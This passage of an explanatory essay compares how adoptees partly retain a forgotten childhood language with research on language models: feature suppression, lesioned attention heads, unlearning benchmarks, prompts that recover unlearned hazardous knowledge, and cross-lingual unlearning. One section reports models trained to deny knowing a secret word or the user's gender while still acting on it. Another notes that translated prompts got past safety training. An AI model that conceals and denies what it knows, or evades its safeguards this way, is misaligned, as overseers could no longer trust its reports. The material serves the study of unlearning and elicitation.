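The adoptees did not remember words either. After the main experiments, the researchers tested everyone's recognition of Korean childhood vocabulary, and the adoptees averaged 0.46 and the Dutch group 0.48. Whatever had helped the adoptees learn the consonants faster did not help them recognise these words.

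The training involved only listening, but the researchers also recorded each participant repeating Korean syllables, once during the first session and once after the last. Thirty Korean listeners in Seoul identified the consonants without knowing who had spoken, and another thirty rated the pronunciation from 1 to 4. The adoptees' first recordings did not differ significantly from those of the other participants. In the second set, the listeners identified the adoptees' consonants more accurately than the other participants' and rated their pronunciation more highly.

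The evidence on pronunciation is weaker than the summary suggests. The adoptees' advantage was statistically significant when the researchers averaged the scores for each listener, so other Koreans would probably judge these recordings the same way. When they averaged the scores for each speaker, it was no longer significant, because speakers within each group varied so much. We can therefore be much less confident that another 29 adoptees would pronounce Korean better than another 29 Dutch people. Another result makes the transfer from hearing to speech more believable. The adoptees whose hearing improved most in the first half of the training also pronounced the consonants best, while the Dutch group showed no such relationship.

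Age at adoption made no detectable difference in either hearing or speech. The people adopted as young babies had higher raw pronunciation scores, but they were also younger when tested and more often female, and their lead disappeared once the researchers adjusted for these differences. With only 14 and 15 people in the subgroups, the study could have missed a modest advantage for either. Still, adoptees who had never said a word of Korean did as well as those who had once spoken it. Training can't have restored a blocked ability to speak Korean in people who had never developed that ability.

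Choi and her colleagues conclude that the adoptees had kept abstract knowledge, such as that a consonant can come in three versions, rather than remembered words. They point to the Korean *p* and *k* sounds, which come in the same three versions. The adoptees pronounced these better than the Dutch group did, even though the training had not included them. But the adoptees were already ahead on the *p* sounds in the first recording, so later training can't account for all of that lead.

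A listening test counts against the possibility that the adoptees are better at telling speech sounds apart in general because they adjusted to two sets early in life. In *Enhanced processing of a lost language*, Choi, Broersma and Cutler (2015) asked the same people whether pairs of Korean or Japanese sounds were the same or different, and the adoptees did no better than the Dutch group. Motivation is harder to exclude. The two groups gave similar reasons for taking part, mostly curiosity and a wish to help research, but Korean may still have meant more to the adoptees because they were born in Korea.

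Experiments with other languages have found the same pattern. *Preserved Implicit Knowledge of a Forgotten Childhood Language* (Bowers, Mattys and Gage, 2009) reports that English speakers exposed to Hindi or Zulu in childhood relearned difficult sound contrasts from those languages, while young people without that exposure learned nothing from the same training. The advantage appeared only in participants under 40. In 2011, Leher Singh and colleagues tested children adopted from India into American families. At first, the adopted children could not distinguish two Hindi consonants any better than other American children. After 64 practice trials they did better, while the other children had not improved.

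### Where the advantage disappears

In 2003, Christophe Pallier and colleagues found no trace of Korean in adults whom French families had adopted from Korea between the ages of three and eight, late enough for them to have spoken the language well. According to Oh, Au and colleagues in *Childhood Language Memory in Adult Heritage Language (Re)Learners*, these adults could not pick out Korean sentences from sentences in other languages they didn't know, and later work found them no better than other French people at telling Korean speech sounds apart. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, also found no difference between the two groups as they listened.

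The listening results are compatible with those from the Netherlands. Pallier's participants had not relearned any Korean before the tests, and the Dutch adoptees also showed no advantage until training began. Testing people before they relearn a language can miss a trace that would help them relearn it faster.

A test can also miss the benefit of early exposure if it comes too late. Hyeon-Sook Park compared students of Korean in Sweden after about two years of study and found that those adopted from Korea perceived its sounds no better than their classmates did. Choi and colleagues suggest that early exposure helps mainly at the start of relearning, which fits when the adoptees were ahead in their own experiment. If everyone eventually reaches a similar level, a later test won't detect a faster start. But this explanation also makes it harder to refute the claim that early exposure helps,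 because it can explain a negative result from any study that tests people after a long course.

Another Swedish study had mixed results. Kenneth Hyltenstam and colleagues compared adoptees who had studied Korean for an average of 2.1 years with native Swedes who had studied it for 4.1 years. The native Swedes judged Korean grammar more accurately, as one might expect after twice as much study, but were no better at distinguishing its sounds. A third of the adoptees distinguished the sounds better than the best of the native Swedes. Early exposure seems to have given some of the adoptees an advantage with Korean sounds, but no evident advantage with grammar.

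Oh, Au and colleagues tried to observe the early phase of relearning in an ordinary classroom. At a university in Minnesota, they tested 19 adoptees in about the second week of a beginners' Korean course. Nearly all of them had left Korea before their first birthday. The researchers compared them with classmates who had no childhood exposure to Korean and with 19 adoptees who had never taken a Korean class. Each participant heard two words that differed in one consonant, then said which one a second speaker repeated, so guessing would give 50%.

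The adoptees taking the class got 81% right, their classmates 77% and the adoptees outside the class 69%. Native speakers got 95%. Oh and colleagues emphasise the clear difference between the two groups of adoptees, which they take as a sign that two weeks of classes can reawaken an infant memory. But a class teaches people something whether or not they have a memory to reawaken. The relevant comparison for memory is between adoptees and classmates, and that difference was not statistically significant. An earlier study, which included 11 of the same adoptees, had found a larger gap. The gap shrank in the bigger sample, which is a reason for caution about the classroom result, but not about the Dutch one, where the researchers measured both groups before and after the same training.

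An advantage lasted longer among people who had overheard a language in childhood. Terry Au and colleagues studied university students in Los Angeles whose parents had spoken Spanish to the grandparents but not to them. The students had overheard it for an average of about nine hours a week for at least three years before starting school, and much less afterwards. By the second year of university Spanish, their consonants were close to native speakers', and native listeners rated their accents better than those of classmates who had first encountered Spanish in high school or later.

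The overhearers' grammar did not benefit in the same way. On points that late learners find especially difficult, people who had spoken Spanish as children did better than the late learners and the overhearers. Hearing the language seems to have prepared the overhearers to pronounce it, while grammar depended more on having used it. Similarly, the receptive bilinguals of Nain had gaps in the endings they had mostly only heard. The comparison with adoptees is imperfect, because a child in a Spanish-speaking family in Los Angeles goes on hearing at least the accents of relatives and neighbours, so continued exposure may explain part of the overhearers' lasting advantage.

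### Chinese tones

In Mandarin, changing a syllable's tone can change the word. Pierce, Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Mapping the unconscious maintenance of a lost first language*, scanned girls' brains as they listened to such tones. The girls had been adopted from China into French-speaking families at an average age of 12.8 months, had heard only French since, and had no conscious memory of Chinese. Their brains responded like those of girls who spoke both Chinese and French, and unlike those of girls who had only ever known French. The participants had practised with the sounds before the scans, so the results did not entirely rule out quick relearning.

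Norrman, Bylund and Thierry (2021), in *Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees*, tested participants without any practice beforehand. The participants were 19 young adults whom Swedish families had adopted from China at an average age of 18 months, along with Chinese exchange students and native Swedes. They watched a silent comedy while a syllable repeated in their earphones. Occasionally its tone changed, which matters in Chinese, or its vowel changed in a way that matters only in Swedish. The researchers recorded the brain's electrical response to an unexpected sound in a series, which requires no effort or attention.

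In the Chinese students and the adoptees, the change of tone produced a larger response than the change of vowel, while in the native Swedes the two responses were about the same size. The gap between the responses was smaller in the adoptees than in the Chinese students and only just statistically significant on its own, but there was stronger evidence that the adoptees differed from the Swedes. The adoptees' gap did not depend on how old they were when they left China.

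The experiment doesn't support the word "irreversible" in the title. The adoptees' sensitivity to tones had lasted through more than 15 years in Sweden, but nobody had tried to remove it or tested the same people again at 50. Some of them had briefly visited China or received some instruction in Chinese during their first years at school. None could speak the language, but a few lessons might have refreshed their sensitivity to tones.

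These results are hard to reconcile with Pallier's scans. Oh and colleagues suggest that age at adoption may matter, or that infants acquire tones earlier than consonants and vowels. The tasks also differed. Pallier's participants listened to whole sentences, and a remaining sensitivity to certain sounds may not help someone who no longer knows the words. Whatever the reason, a negative result on one measure evidently doesn't show that a person has retained nothing of a language.

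### Lost access or a weaker memory

Many researchers take savings in relearning as evidence that a forgotten language is still in memory but hard to reach. Mickan and colleagues, for example, describe attrition as a problem of access rather than a loss of the memory itself. There are several accounts of how access might fail.

The linguist Michel Paradis proposed that every word has an activation threshold, the amount of stimulation it needs before a person can retrieve it. Each successful retrieval lowers the threshold. Disuse gradually raises it, and so does using competing words, such as the translation in another language. When the threshold is high enough, the person can't retrieve the word without relearning it. The idea can also explain why people lose the ability to say a word before they lose the ability to understand it, if hearing the word supplies some of the stimulation that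 speakers must generate themselves.

The psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork distinguish a memory's storage strength, which is how well the person has learned something, from its retrieval strength, which is how easily it comes to mind at the moment. In their theory, disuse lowers retrieval strength but not storage strength. Oh and colleagues draw on this theory to explain the adoptees' results, arguing that relearning rebuilds the retrieval strength of what they had stored as children. Paradis's thresholds would play much the same role as low retrieval strength, but he explains more about what raises them.

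On a third account, the newer language suppresses the older one. This account is based on retrieval-induced forgetting. People who study pairs such as *fruit–apple* and *fruit–banana*, and then practise recalling only *banana*, later recall *apple* less well than words from categories they did not practise. Many psychologists believe that the brain inhibits *apple* to stop it from interfering with recall of *banana*, though others explain the effect without inhibition. A word and its translation compete in a similar way because they share a meaning.

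Mickan and colleagues tested whether using one language can cause forgetting in another. Dutch speakers learned a set of Spanish words and, a day later, named half of the same objects in Dutch or English. After a 20-minute break, they remembered fewer of the Spanish words for those objects than for the others, and naming the objects in English caused more forgetting than naming them in their native Dutch. A week later, they were still slower to produce the affected words. Because the researchers chose which words to interfere with, the experiment shows that using the other language caused the forgetting, which a survey of former speakers could not show.

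However, this is far from explaining the loss of a first language. Benjamin Levy and colleagues reported in 2007 that English speakers who practised naming things in Spanish had more trouble retrieving the English words, but Elin Runnqvist and Albert Costa could not replicate the effect in 2012. The original study also tested retrieval indirectly, by having people produce rhymes. It remains uncertain whether a few rounds of practice can make it harder to retrieve words that a person has used since infancy.

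The most direct evidence for inhibition in adoptees comes from Norrman and colleagues. When the tone changed, alpha waves, a rhythm that other researchers have linked to inhibition, increased in the adoptees' brains but not in those of the other two groups. Norrman and colleagues infer that the adoptees were suppressing a response to tones, which would only distract them in Swedish. But alpha waves also accompany attention and monitoring, as the researchers acknowledge, and the experiment did not distinguish between these explanations. Adoptees who responded more strongly to Chinese tones also tended to respond more strongly to Swedish vowels, so there was no sign that keeping one language had weakened the other.

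Savings alone don't establish any of these accounts. Murre and Chessa's model produces savings using only a single memory strength that fades, with no blocked access. On that model, a person who relearns a list in 70% of the original time has lost 70% of the memory. The same score would also fit a perfectly stored memory that had become hard to reach. Savings can rule out complete erasure, but they can't distinguish suppression from partial damage.

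Other findings help a little in distinguishing inhibition from loss. If the newer language suppressed the old one as a whole, easing that suppression should bring back even words that nobody had practised. De Bot and Stoessel could not confirm this, and most of the words revived by a stay abroad were ones that people had met again there. This suggests that each word has its own strength or threshold, although the evidence comes from two people in one case and a short visit in the other. The missionaries' savings seemed to decline over the years, as they would if the memories themselves were fading. The Dutch adoptees kept an advantage with consonants but had no detectable advantage with words. For languages abandoned in early childhood, partial loss that spares some of the sound system seems to me the most natural reading, though inhibition may also play a part.

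### Traces, disuse and punishment

An adoptee who learns Korean consonants quickly still cannot understand Korean. Native listeners correctly identified 89% of the consonants that Koreans produced and rated them 3.54 out of 4. Even after training, the adoptees scored significantly lower on every consonant. To use the language, they would have to learn nearly all of its vocabulary and grammar, as a Dutch beginner would. Faster relearning is evidence that a trace of the language remains, but that trace may be far too small to count as comprehension.

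Faster relearning, known as savings, may not mean that the old memory has come back. *A double dissociation between savings and long-term memory in motor learning* reports experiments in which people adapted their movements to a disturbance, lost the adaptation and then adapted again. The researchers separated the part of the adaptation that fades quickly from the part that lasts. People adapted faster the second time, but only the part that fades quickly developed faster. The result may not carry over from movements to words, but it is a reason not to treat savings as a direct measure of what someone has stored.

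The same caution applies to the relearning test for language models, which borrows Ebbinghaus's logic. How the knowledge was lost also matters. A person forgets a language through years of not hearing or using it, but a model's weights don't change until someone trains it again. The closest equivalent to disuse in a model is further training on other material, which may overwrite what it learned before. Unlearning trains the model directly on the forget set.

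Refusal training especially closely resembles retrieval-induced forgetting. A person who practises *fruit–banana* strengthens one response to the cue "fruit" and finds it harder to give another. Training a model to answer "I don't know" when asked for an author's birthplace likewise strengthens a response that competes with the birthplace. In the human experiments, forgetting occurred only when people actively retrieved the competing words, not when they merely read them. A model learns every text by continuing it, so it is always producing words in this sense.

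Research on movement gives one reason to think that a penalty could preserve more of an ability than disuse does. *Visuomotor adaptation across the lifespan* cites an experiment by Tomoko Kitago and colleagues in which young adults learned to steer a cursor that moved at an angle to their hand. Some then unlearned the skill by practising with a normal cursor, while others let it fade with time. When the angle returned, those who had unlearned the skill showed greater savings, meaning a bigger speed-up in relearning.

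The adoptees stopped hearing Korean, and most were too young to have learned much of it. As far as these studies report, nobody corrected them for speaking it. Some former speakers of Inuttitut faced punishment or mockery for speaking it, and they also stopped using it. A model penalised for an answer has had the penalty without the disuse, and it had usually learned the answer well beforehand, so we can't judge how much such a model has lost from the faint traces of Korean that adoptees retain.

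## Experiments that block a model's output and test its understanding

Researchers can take a language model that reads and writes French, block its French output, and test the same model before and after. This was impossible with the seventeen receptive bilinguals in Nain, because nobody could measure how well they would have known Inuttitut if they had kept speaking it. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, makes this before-and-after comparison with Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Suppressing a single French-specific feature stopped the model from producing French but left its comprehension of French intact.

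### Switching off French

A sparse autoencoder rewrites h, the model's activations at one layer, as a sum:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each a is zero or positive and is that feature's strength on the current token. The constant b is the same for every text. An autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the method, added a penalty for activity during training to keep most of them inactive at any moment. Researchers work out what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it most. The sum is approximate, and *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that editing features cannot affect whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

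To find features for particular languages, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, gave three open models the same sentences in ten languages. They then scored every feature:

score for French = mean activation on French − average of its mean activations on the other nine languages

For most languages, one feature scored far above the rest. These features respond to context as well as vocabulary. When a French or Korean noun followed the beginning of a Spanish sentence, the Spanish feature became more active on that noun and the feature for the noun's own language became less active. The features apparently represent the language of the passage, which is information a model needs to continue it.

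The Gemma 3 study reports that the model could still read French with the French feature suppressed, as expected if the feature works mainly as a switch for output. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, also stayed intact. The study concludes that such interventions change what a model tends to say but not what it knows, and suggests that the same may be true of further training.

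The study appears to be available only as an abstract, which gives no scores. The researchers also measured translation, but the abstract does not report the result. The difficulty of the comprehension test matters a great deal, because a test of the gist of French passages could miss gaps in Gemma's grammar, as the story test did in Nain.

Other work supports the idea of a switch. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025), changing one feature at one layer of a Gemma model shifted its output into Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French with up to 90% success, while largely preserving the meaning. But harm from removing a feature does not by itself establish what the feature does. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 22 features that appeared in all four searches for translation features in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Only one in each model behaved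 like a translation switch, improving translations when strengthened and harming them when removed. Removing one of the others lowered translation scores by 8 to 15 points, but strengthening it did not help.

Deng and colleagues seem at first to have found the opposite of the Gemma 3 result. They removed the two highest-scoring features for a language by subtracting the part of the activations that lay along each one:

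h′ = h − (h · d)d, where d has length 1

Removing a language's features sharply increased the model's prediction error on text in that language and had much less effect on other languages. Removing both French features together often did more harm than the sum of the harms from removing each one alone. In some layers it also harmed Spanish, because the second French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features. Deng and colleagues describe the result as a loss of abilities in one language.

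Their measure, however, was

loss = average of −log P(next French token | the French text so far)

The model reads French in this test, but the score depends only on how likely it is to write the next French word. An intervention that divides the probability of every correct French token by ten raises the loss by ln 10, or about 2.3, even if the model understands the text as well as before. A model that had stopped understanding French would also have a higher loss. The experiment is therefore compatible with the Gemma 3 result but does not independently test comprehension.

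### Lesions that also damage comprehension

Another way to block production is to disable parts of the network. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) disabled attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The aim was to imitate aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, broken phrases but understand relatively well, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but say little of substance and understand poorly.

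The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia retelling Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They then gave 11 open models the same tasks. For each model, they ranked the heads by how aphasic its answer became when they disabled that head alone. They disabled more and more heads in that order until the classifier gave the intended type of aphasia a probability above one half, then restored any heads that weren't needed. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and type of aphasia. With 101 heads disabled, Llama-2-13B retold Cinderella as "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me", although it still said it knew the story.

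That model did badly on comprehension. Every model had to complete 15 short items by picking a word from a list of six, answering a yes-or-no question, or repeating a word or sentence exactly. The damaged Llama got 2 right, down from 8 before the damage. Across all 54 lesions, the median score was 4, compared with 8.5 for the intact models. The Qwen3.5 models, the newest in the study, scored highest when intact, with 13 or 14 items correct, but their median fell to 4.5 after lesioning.

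Broca's aphasia tends to spare comprehension, but even the lesions that produced Broca-like speech rarely did. Of those 15 lesions, 13 lowered the model's score by at least three items. The full set included some exceptions, such as disabling a single head of Pythia-6.9B, which made the model's Cinderella story resemble Wernicke's aphasia while its score on the short items rose from 6 to 8. The search was only for lesions that caused aphasic output, not for ones that also left comprehension intact.

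These results differ from the French one partly because the researchers removed different things. The French feature is one direction that seems to mark the language in use, whereas the lesions disabled as many as 578 heads. A follow-up test suggests that the lesions impaired the models' writing mainly by disrupting how they processed the prompt. When the researchers disabled the heads only while the model wrote its answer, and not while it read the prompt, 53 of the 54 lesions no longer had their intended effect.

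The effect of a lesion depends on which weights are removed, not just how many. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) removed one type of attention weight from the first 13 layers of a small Gemma model, and the model's answers shrank to about a tenth of their usual length. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights left the length unchanged.

A lesion that disrupted only writing would also lower the comprehension score, because all 15 items require the model to write something and repetition counts only if it is exact. Even before any damage, Llama-2-13B failed every repetition item because it added words of its own, such as "Sure!" before "Breakfast". The results on two MMLU subjects are harder to explain this way, because the researchers compared the probabilities of the four answer letters without asking the model to write anything. Every lesion in the Llama-2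 models reduced their accuracy in world history from about 70% to between 20% and 27%, roughly what guessing would give.

Comparing probabilities has a problem of its own, which Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, works out. Let a be the log-probability of the right word, b that of a wrong alternative, and c that of whichever word the model considers most likely. Then

comprehension score = a − b

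production score = a − c

Both scores share the term a, so anything that lowers a lowers both, even if it does nothing to comprehension in particular. When Saldaña Ulloa damaged three small models, changes in a explained 96% of the variation in production damage and 57% of the variation in comprehension damage. The correlation between the two kinds of damage was between 0.22 and 0.48, but fell to 0.13 when a was removed from the calculation. A fall in both scores is therefore weak evidence that one mechanism serves both production and comprehension.

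The same arithmetic could make production and comprehension appear separate. If blocking French lowers the log-probability of every French word by 5, the model will usually write an English word instead, but the difference in log-probability between any two French words stays the same. Comprehension would therefore almost certainly appear intact on a test that has the model choose between two French continuations. A question in English about a French passage avoids this problem because the answer contains no French. The Gemma 3 result would be strong evidence of preserved comprehension if the researchers tested it that way, but the abstract does not describe the test.

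### Facts a model uses but does not state

A model can also withhold a single fact while still using it. For *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a game based on Taboo, in which one player describes a word without saying it. Each copy had its own secret word, such as "smile". The word never appeared in the training conversations, so the model had to infer it from the hints it was learning to give.

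When the researchers asked for the secret word directly, none of the 20 models revealed it. They then gave the models' hints to another language model, which guessed the word at least once in ten attempts for 19 of the 20 models, and in 54.5% of attempts overall. Hints this informative would be unlikely if the models did not represent the word in some form. This is latent knowledge, meaning knowledge that another test reveals when ordinary questions do not.

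The models also learned not to confirm a correct guess, although their training conversations included only incorrect guesses. A researcher who asked whether the secret word was "smile" would get no confirmation and might conclude that the model did not know the word. Suppression can therefore affect recognition tests as well as open questions, at least when the tests ask the model to confirm the fact itself.

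Later that year, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained a model to know a user's gender without saying so. The training data included 500 questions on subjects such as health and lifestyle. The answers suited a woman in one version of the model and a man in another. Other examples taught the model to deny knowing the user's gender. The researchers then gave it new questions with two possible answers. The right answer depended on the user's gender, which the question didn't reveal. The original model, without this training, performed at about chance. The trained model did about as well as the original did when the original was told the user's gender. But when asked directly, the trained model replied that it had no information about the user's gender.

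In a third setting, a version of Llama 3.3 70B followed instructions, such as to reply in Polish, that were written in a simple code, but learned never to reveal them. This demonstration is less clean because the original model could already decode some of the instructions.

These experiments show that a model can deny knowing a fact and still act on it, but not that unlearning usually leaves a model in that state. Their training rewarded the model for using the fact while teaching it to conceal the fact, and ordinary unlearning includes no reward that would keep the fact available. It is also debatable whether the second model knows that the user is a woman or has only learned to answer as if she were. But this habit also shaped its answers to new questions, so the model's denial was a poor guide to what it had learned.

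When a model refuses a harmful request, the refusal does not show how the model understood the request. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues looked for separate representations of harmfulness and refusal, and tested them by adding each one, as a steering vector, to the model's activations to change its behaviour. Adding the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Adding the refusal direction tended to produce refusals directly, without reversing the models' judgement of whether the instruction was harmful. Like the French feature, the refusal direction seems to alter the response more than the interpretation of the input. But a model can understand that a request is harmful without knowing the answer, and could refuse a question about a hazardous procedure that it never learned.

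### Choosing, recalling and rewording

People who have stopped using a language can often recognize words they no longer recall. If unlearning worked the same way, a model would be better at choosing the right answer from a list than at producing it. Results from the two tests are hard to compare, because a model that has undergone unlearning can fail either one for reasons unrelated to what it knows.

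*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared 12 unlearning methods on the hazardous-knowledge benchmark WMDP, using open questions as well as the usual multiple-choice ones. Models with the same multiple-choice score sometimes did very differently on open questions, and some produced malformed text. Open questions also revealed damage to unrelated abilities. After TAR, which is designed to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge, a model was noticeably worse at ordinary open questions than after RMU, which scrambles internal representations.

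Multiple-choice scores also depend on whether researchers compare the probabilities of the four letters or of the four written-out answers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that brief retraining brought back the original accuracy when the researchers scored letters, but not when they scored the text of the answers. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore come from the model relearning how to answer a multiple-choice question.

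Unlearning could also block only the exact questions used in training, so that rewording them would bring the answers back. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) tested several unlearning methods on reworded questions and found little sign of this. Scores ranged from 3.7 percentage points lower than on the original questions to 1.6 points higher, and most were lower. Suppression tied to exact wording is therefore unlikely, but a model that had learned to avoid a whole topic would also avoid reworded questions about it. Larger changes can matter more. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that the language and script of a question could determine whether unlearning appeared to have succeeded.

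Jang and colleagues tried a wider range of prompts on models treated with eight unlearning methods. They gave the models worked examples, restated questions as conversations or poems, replaced technical terms, translated the questions and added irrelevant text. They tested knowledge of hazardous biology with WMDP and general knowledge with a short version of MMLU.

| Unlearning method | Hazardous biology with altered prompts | General knowledge |
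|---|---|---|
| Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) | Up to 57.3% | Mostly preserved |
| RMU, PullBack & proJect, Representation Rerouting | No significant change | Close to the original model |
| TAR, Gradient Difference, Representation Noising, RMU with latent adversarial training | Little or no recovery | Worse than the original model |

Unlearning with ELM cut the Zephyr model's score from 66.5% to about 30%, and one altered prompt recovered about three-quarters of the lost accuracy. Chance is an implausible explanation for a gain this large across 1,273 questions. None of the other methods showed a comparable gain, but models from other families also recovered some accuracy after ELM. This is good evidence that ELM suppressed much of the knowledge, because no prompt could have supplied the answers to so many different questions.

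Results for the methods that held up are harder to interpret, because a failed prompt shows only that this one prompt did not work. RMU, PullBack & proJect and Representation Rerouting passed without much loss of general knowledge. Four other methods passed but made the model worse overall, and they may have resisted the prompts partly because the model had become less able to answer questions at all. Jang and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake of concluding that a prompt has recovered knowledge when it hasn't. They argue that problems with answer format better explain many earlier reports that unlearned material had been retrieved.

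### Right answers without the knowledge

When Jang and colleagues tested RMU, about 40% of the model's properly formed answers were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. This doesn't establish that the model retained some hazardous knowledge, because a model can score above 25% without knowing any of the answers.

Suppose first that a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest:

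score = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

A score of 40% then means that the model knows 20% of the answers. But if it knows none of them and can rule out one wrong option in every question, it will score 33%, and if it can rule out two, it will score 50%. General knowledge of biology might easily let it do this for some questions. The correct option might also stand out because it is longer than the others or repeats a word from the question. A model may also favour one letter, which would raise or lower its score depending on how often that letter is correct. *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) reports that a small Gemma model chose A for 62% of the questions after unlearning with RMU, compared with 25% before.

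Farrell and colleagues reduced the role of luck and letter preference by asking each question with its four options in all 24 possible orders. The original Gemma model answered 560 of the 1,273 biology questions correctly with the options in their usual order, but only 172 correctly in every order. The researchers tested unlearning on those 172. This makes it more likely that the original model had learned the answers, but it also excludes facts the model had learned only weakly.

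Farrell and colleagues illustrated their method with a question about bats and antibiotic resistance, which strongly activated a feature related to evolution and natural selection. With that feature set to zero, the model still gave the right answer with more than 99% probability. Setting it to a sufficiently negative value made the model equally confident in a wrong answer. Across the 24 possible orders of the four answer choices, the altered model was right in 5, close to the 6 expected from guessing. But a model without the knowledge should not be nearly certain of a wrong answer. As they point out, an intervention that destroys information should lead to inconsistent guesses, whereas one that replaces it could produce the same wrong answer every time.

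Reordering the options does not stop a model from eliminating implausible ones or using cues such as an option's length, which is the same in any position. Comparison with a control model that was never trained on the removed material addresses both problems. The control has the same general knowledge and can use the same cues on the same questions, so any advantage the unlearned model has over it needs another explanation.

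The control can also show whether the test can detect the knowledge. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, first checks that a test can distinguish the original model from one retrained without the forget set. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, the original scored 0.18 higher than the retrained model when the researchers marked the chosen letter. When they used a more lenient scoring rule and left the options out of the prompt, the gap shrank to 0.04 on one benchmark and −0.01 on the other. Anyone relying on those scores would have concluded that the original model had never learned the material. On questions about people's identities, the models differed by 0.14 when the researchers marked whether the answer named the right person, but by only 0.05 when they measured overlap in wording.

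With a suitable control, a researcher can estimate how much of the original model's advantage remains:

remaining advantage = (unlearned score − control score) ÷ (original score − control score)

The RMU model's 40% on hazardous biology would not be evidence of retained knowledge if the control also scored 40%, but if the control scored 25%, about 36% of the original advantage would remain. Jang and colleagues compared their models with the guessing rate rather than with a retrained control, so their results can't distinguish between these possibilities. All three models would also have to answer the same questions, since the RMU model may have given properly formed answers mainly to the easier ones.

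## Asking for the suppressed knowledge in another language

In 2023, Suhas Kotha, Jacob Mitchell Springer and Aditi Raghunathan found that translating a prompt could bring back abilities that a language model seemed to have lost. Their paper, *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, proposes that further training mainly changes which task the model infers from a prompt and leaves much of its ability to do other tasks intact. Most of this training is in English, so a request in another language should resemble the training examples less and be less affected. Translating prompts restored some of the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which models had lost while being trained to follow instructions. It also led chatbots to produce some harmful content that safety training had suppressed.

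Those models had learned their abilities from text in many languages. A translated prompt might therefore have reached the suppressed ability, or a separate version the model had learned in the other language. Newer experiments use invented facts, so researchers can choose which languages a model learns them in.

### Shared concepts and separate outputs

Xiang and colleagues start from an account of multilingual models that other researchers developed by studying activations. In this account, the early layers process the words of the input language, the middle layers represent meaning in a form that is largely the same for every language, and the late layers turn that meaning into words of the output language. A model asked in German where an author was born would convert the question into shared concepts, find the birthplace in that shared form, and put it into German.

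If unlearning in English destroyed the link between the author and the birthplace in the middle layers, the model should lose the fact in every language. If it only made the late layers less likely to produce the answer in English, the model should still be able to answer in German.

But translating the question doesn't always distinguish these cases. The model might learn to recognise the author in any language and then suppress the answer. It would then fail in every language even though it still stored the fact.

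### Teaching in one language and unlearning in another

For their experiments, Xiang and colleagues translated the TOFU biographies of invented authors from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught the facts to Qwen2.5-7B in one language, made it unlearn two authors in the same or another language, and questioned it in all five. They repeated the unlearning with five different random choices of authors. A separate model scored each answer by estimating whether the answer and the truth imply each other:

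score = average probability that each implies the other × (1 − probability of contradiction) × (1 − probability that neither follows)

Human judges agreed with this scoring model on 89% of the answers they checked.

Before unlearning, no model scored above 16 in a language in which it had not learned the facts, so the informative results are those in the language it had learned from:

| Language of the facts (score before unlearning) | English unlearning | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
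|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (93) | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese (82) | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German (90) | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian (95) | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish (99) | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

The Turkish row is the most surprising. The model that had learned the facts in Turkish scored only 11 when asked in English, so English unlearning trained it against answers it could hardly give. Yet this lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. Its Turkish score on the authors it was supposed to remember fell by only 2 points, so general damage can't explain the loss. English unlearning must have changed something that the model also uses to answer in Turkish.

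Unlearning transferred more between languages that share an alphabet. Among English, German and Turkish, unlearning in one language lowered scores in another by an average of 28 points. For all other pairs, the average was 6. Xiang and colleagues also conclude that unlearning transfers best from languages common in the model's original training data, such as English and Chinese. The table supports this for English, but Chinese was among the languages from which unlearning transferred least. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since the 16-point drop in English after unlearning in Turkish had a margin of error of 13 points.

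In another version of the experiment, the model learned the facts in all five languages and scored at least 92 in each. After unlearning in English, it scored about 7 in English, 43 in Turkish, 50 in German, 78 in Russian and 92 in Chinese. Someone testing only in English would have concluded that the facts were gone. Unlearning in English, Chinese and Russian lowered the German score by 84 points and the Turkish score by 75, although the unlearning examples included neither language. Using more languages also meant using more unlearning examples, which may explain part of the drop.

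Facts transferred between languages more easily in Gemma 2 9B, the second model tested. After learning the facts in English, it scored 97 in English and 86 in German. Unlearning in English lowered these scores by 94 and 73 points. The model was never trained on these facts in German, so its German answers must have depended on what it had learned in English. The Gemma experiments used only one choice of authors, so their results are less certain than those for Qwen.

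### Answering in the language of the facts

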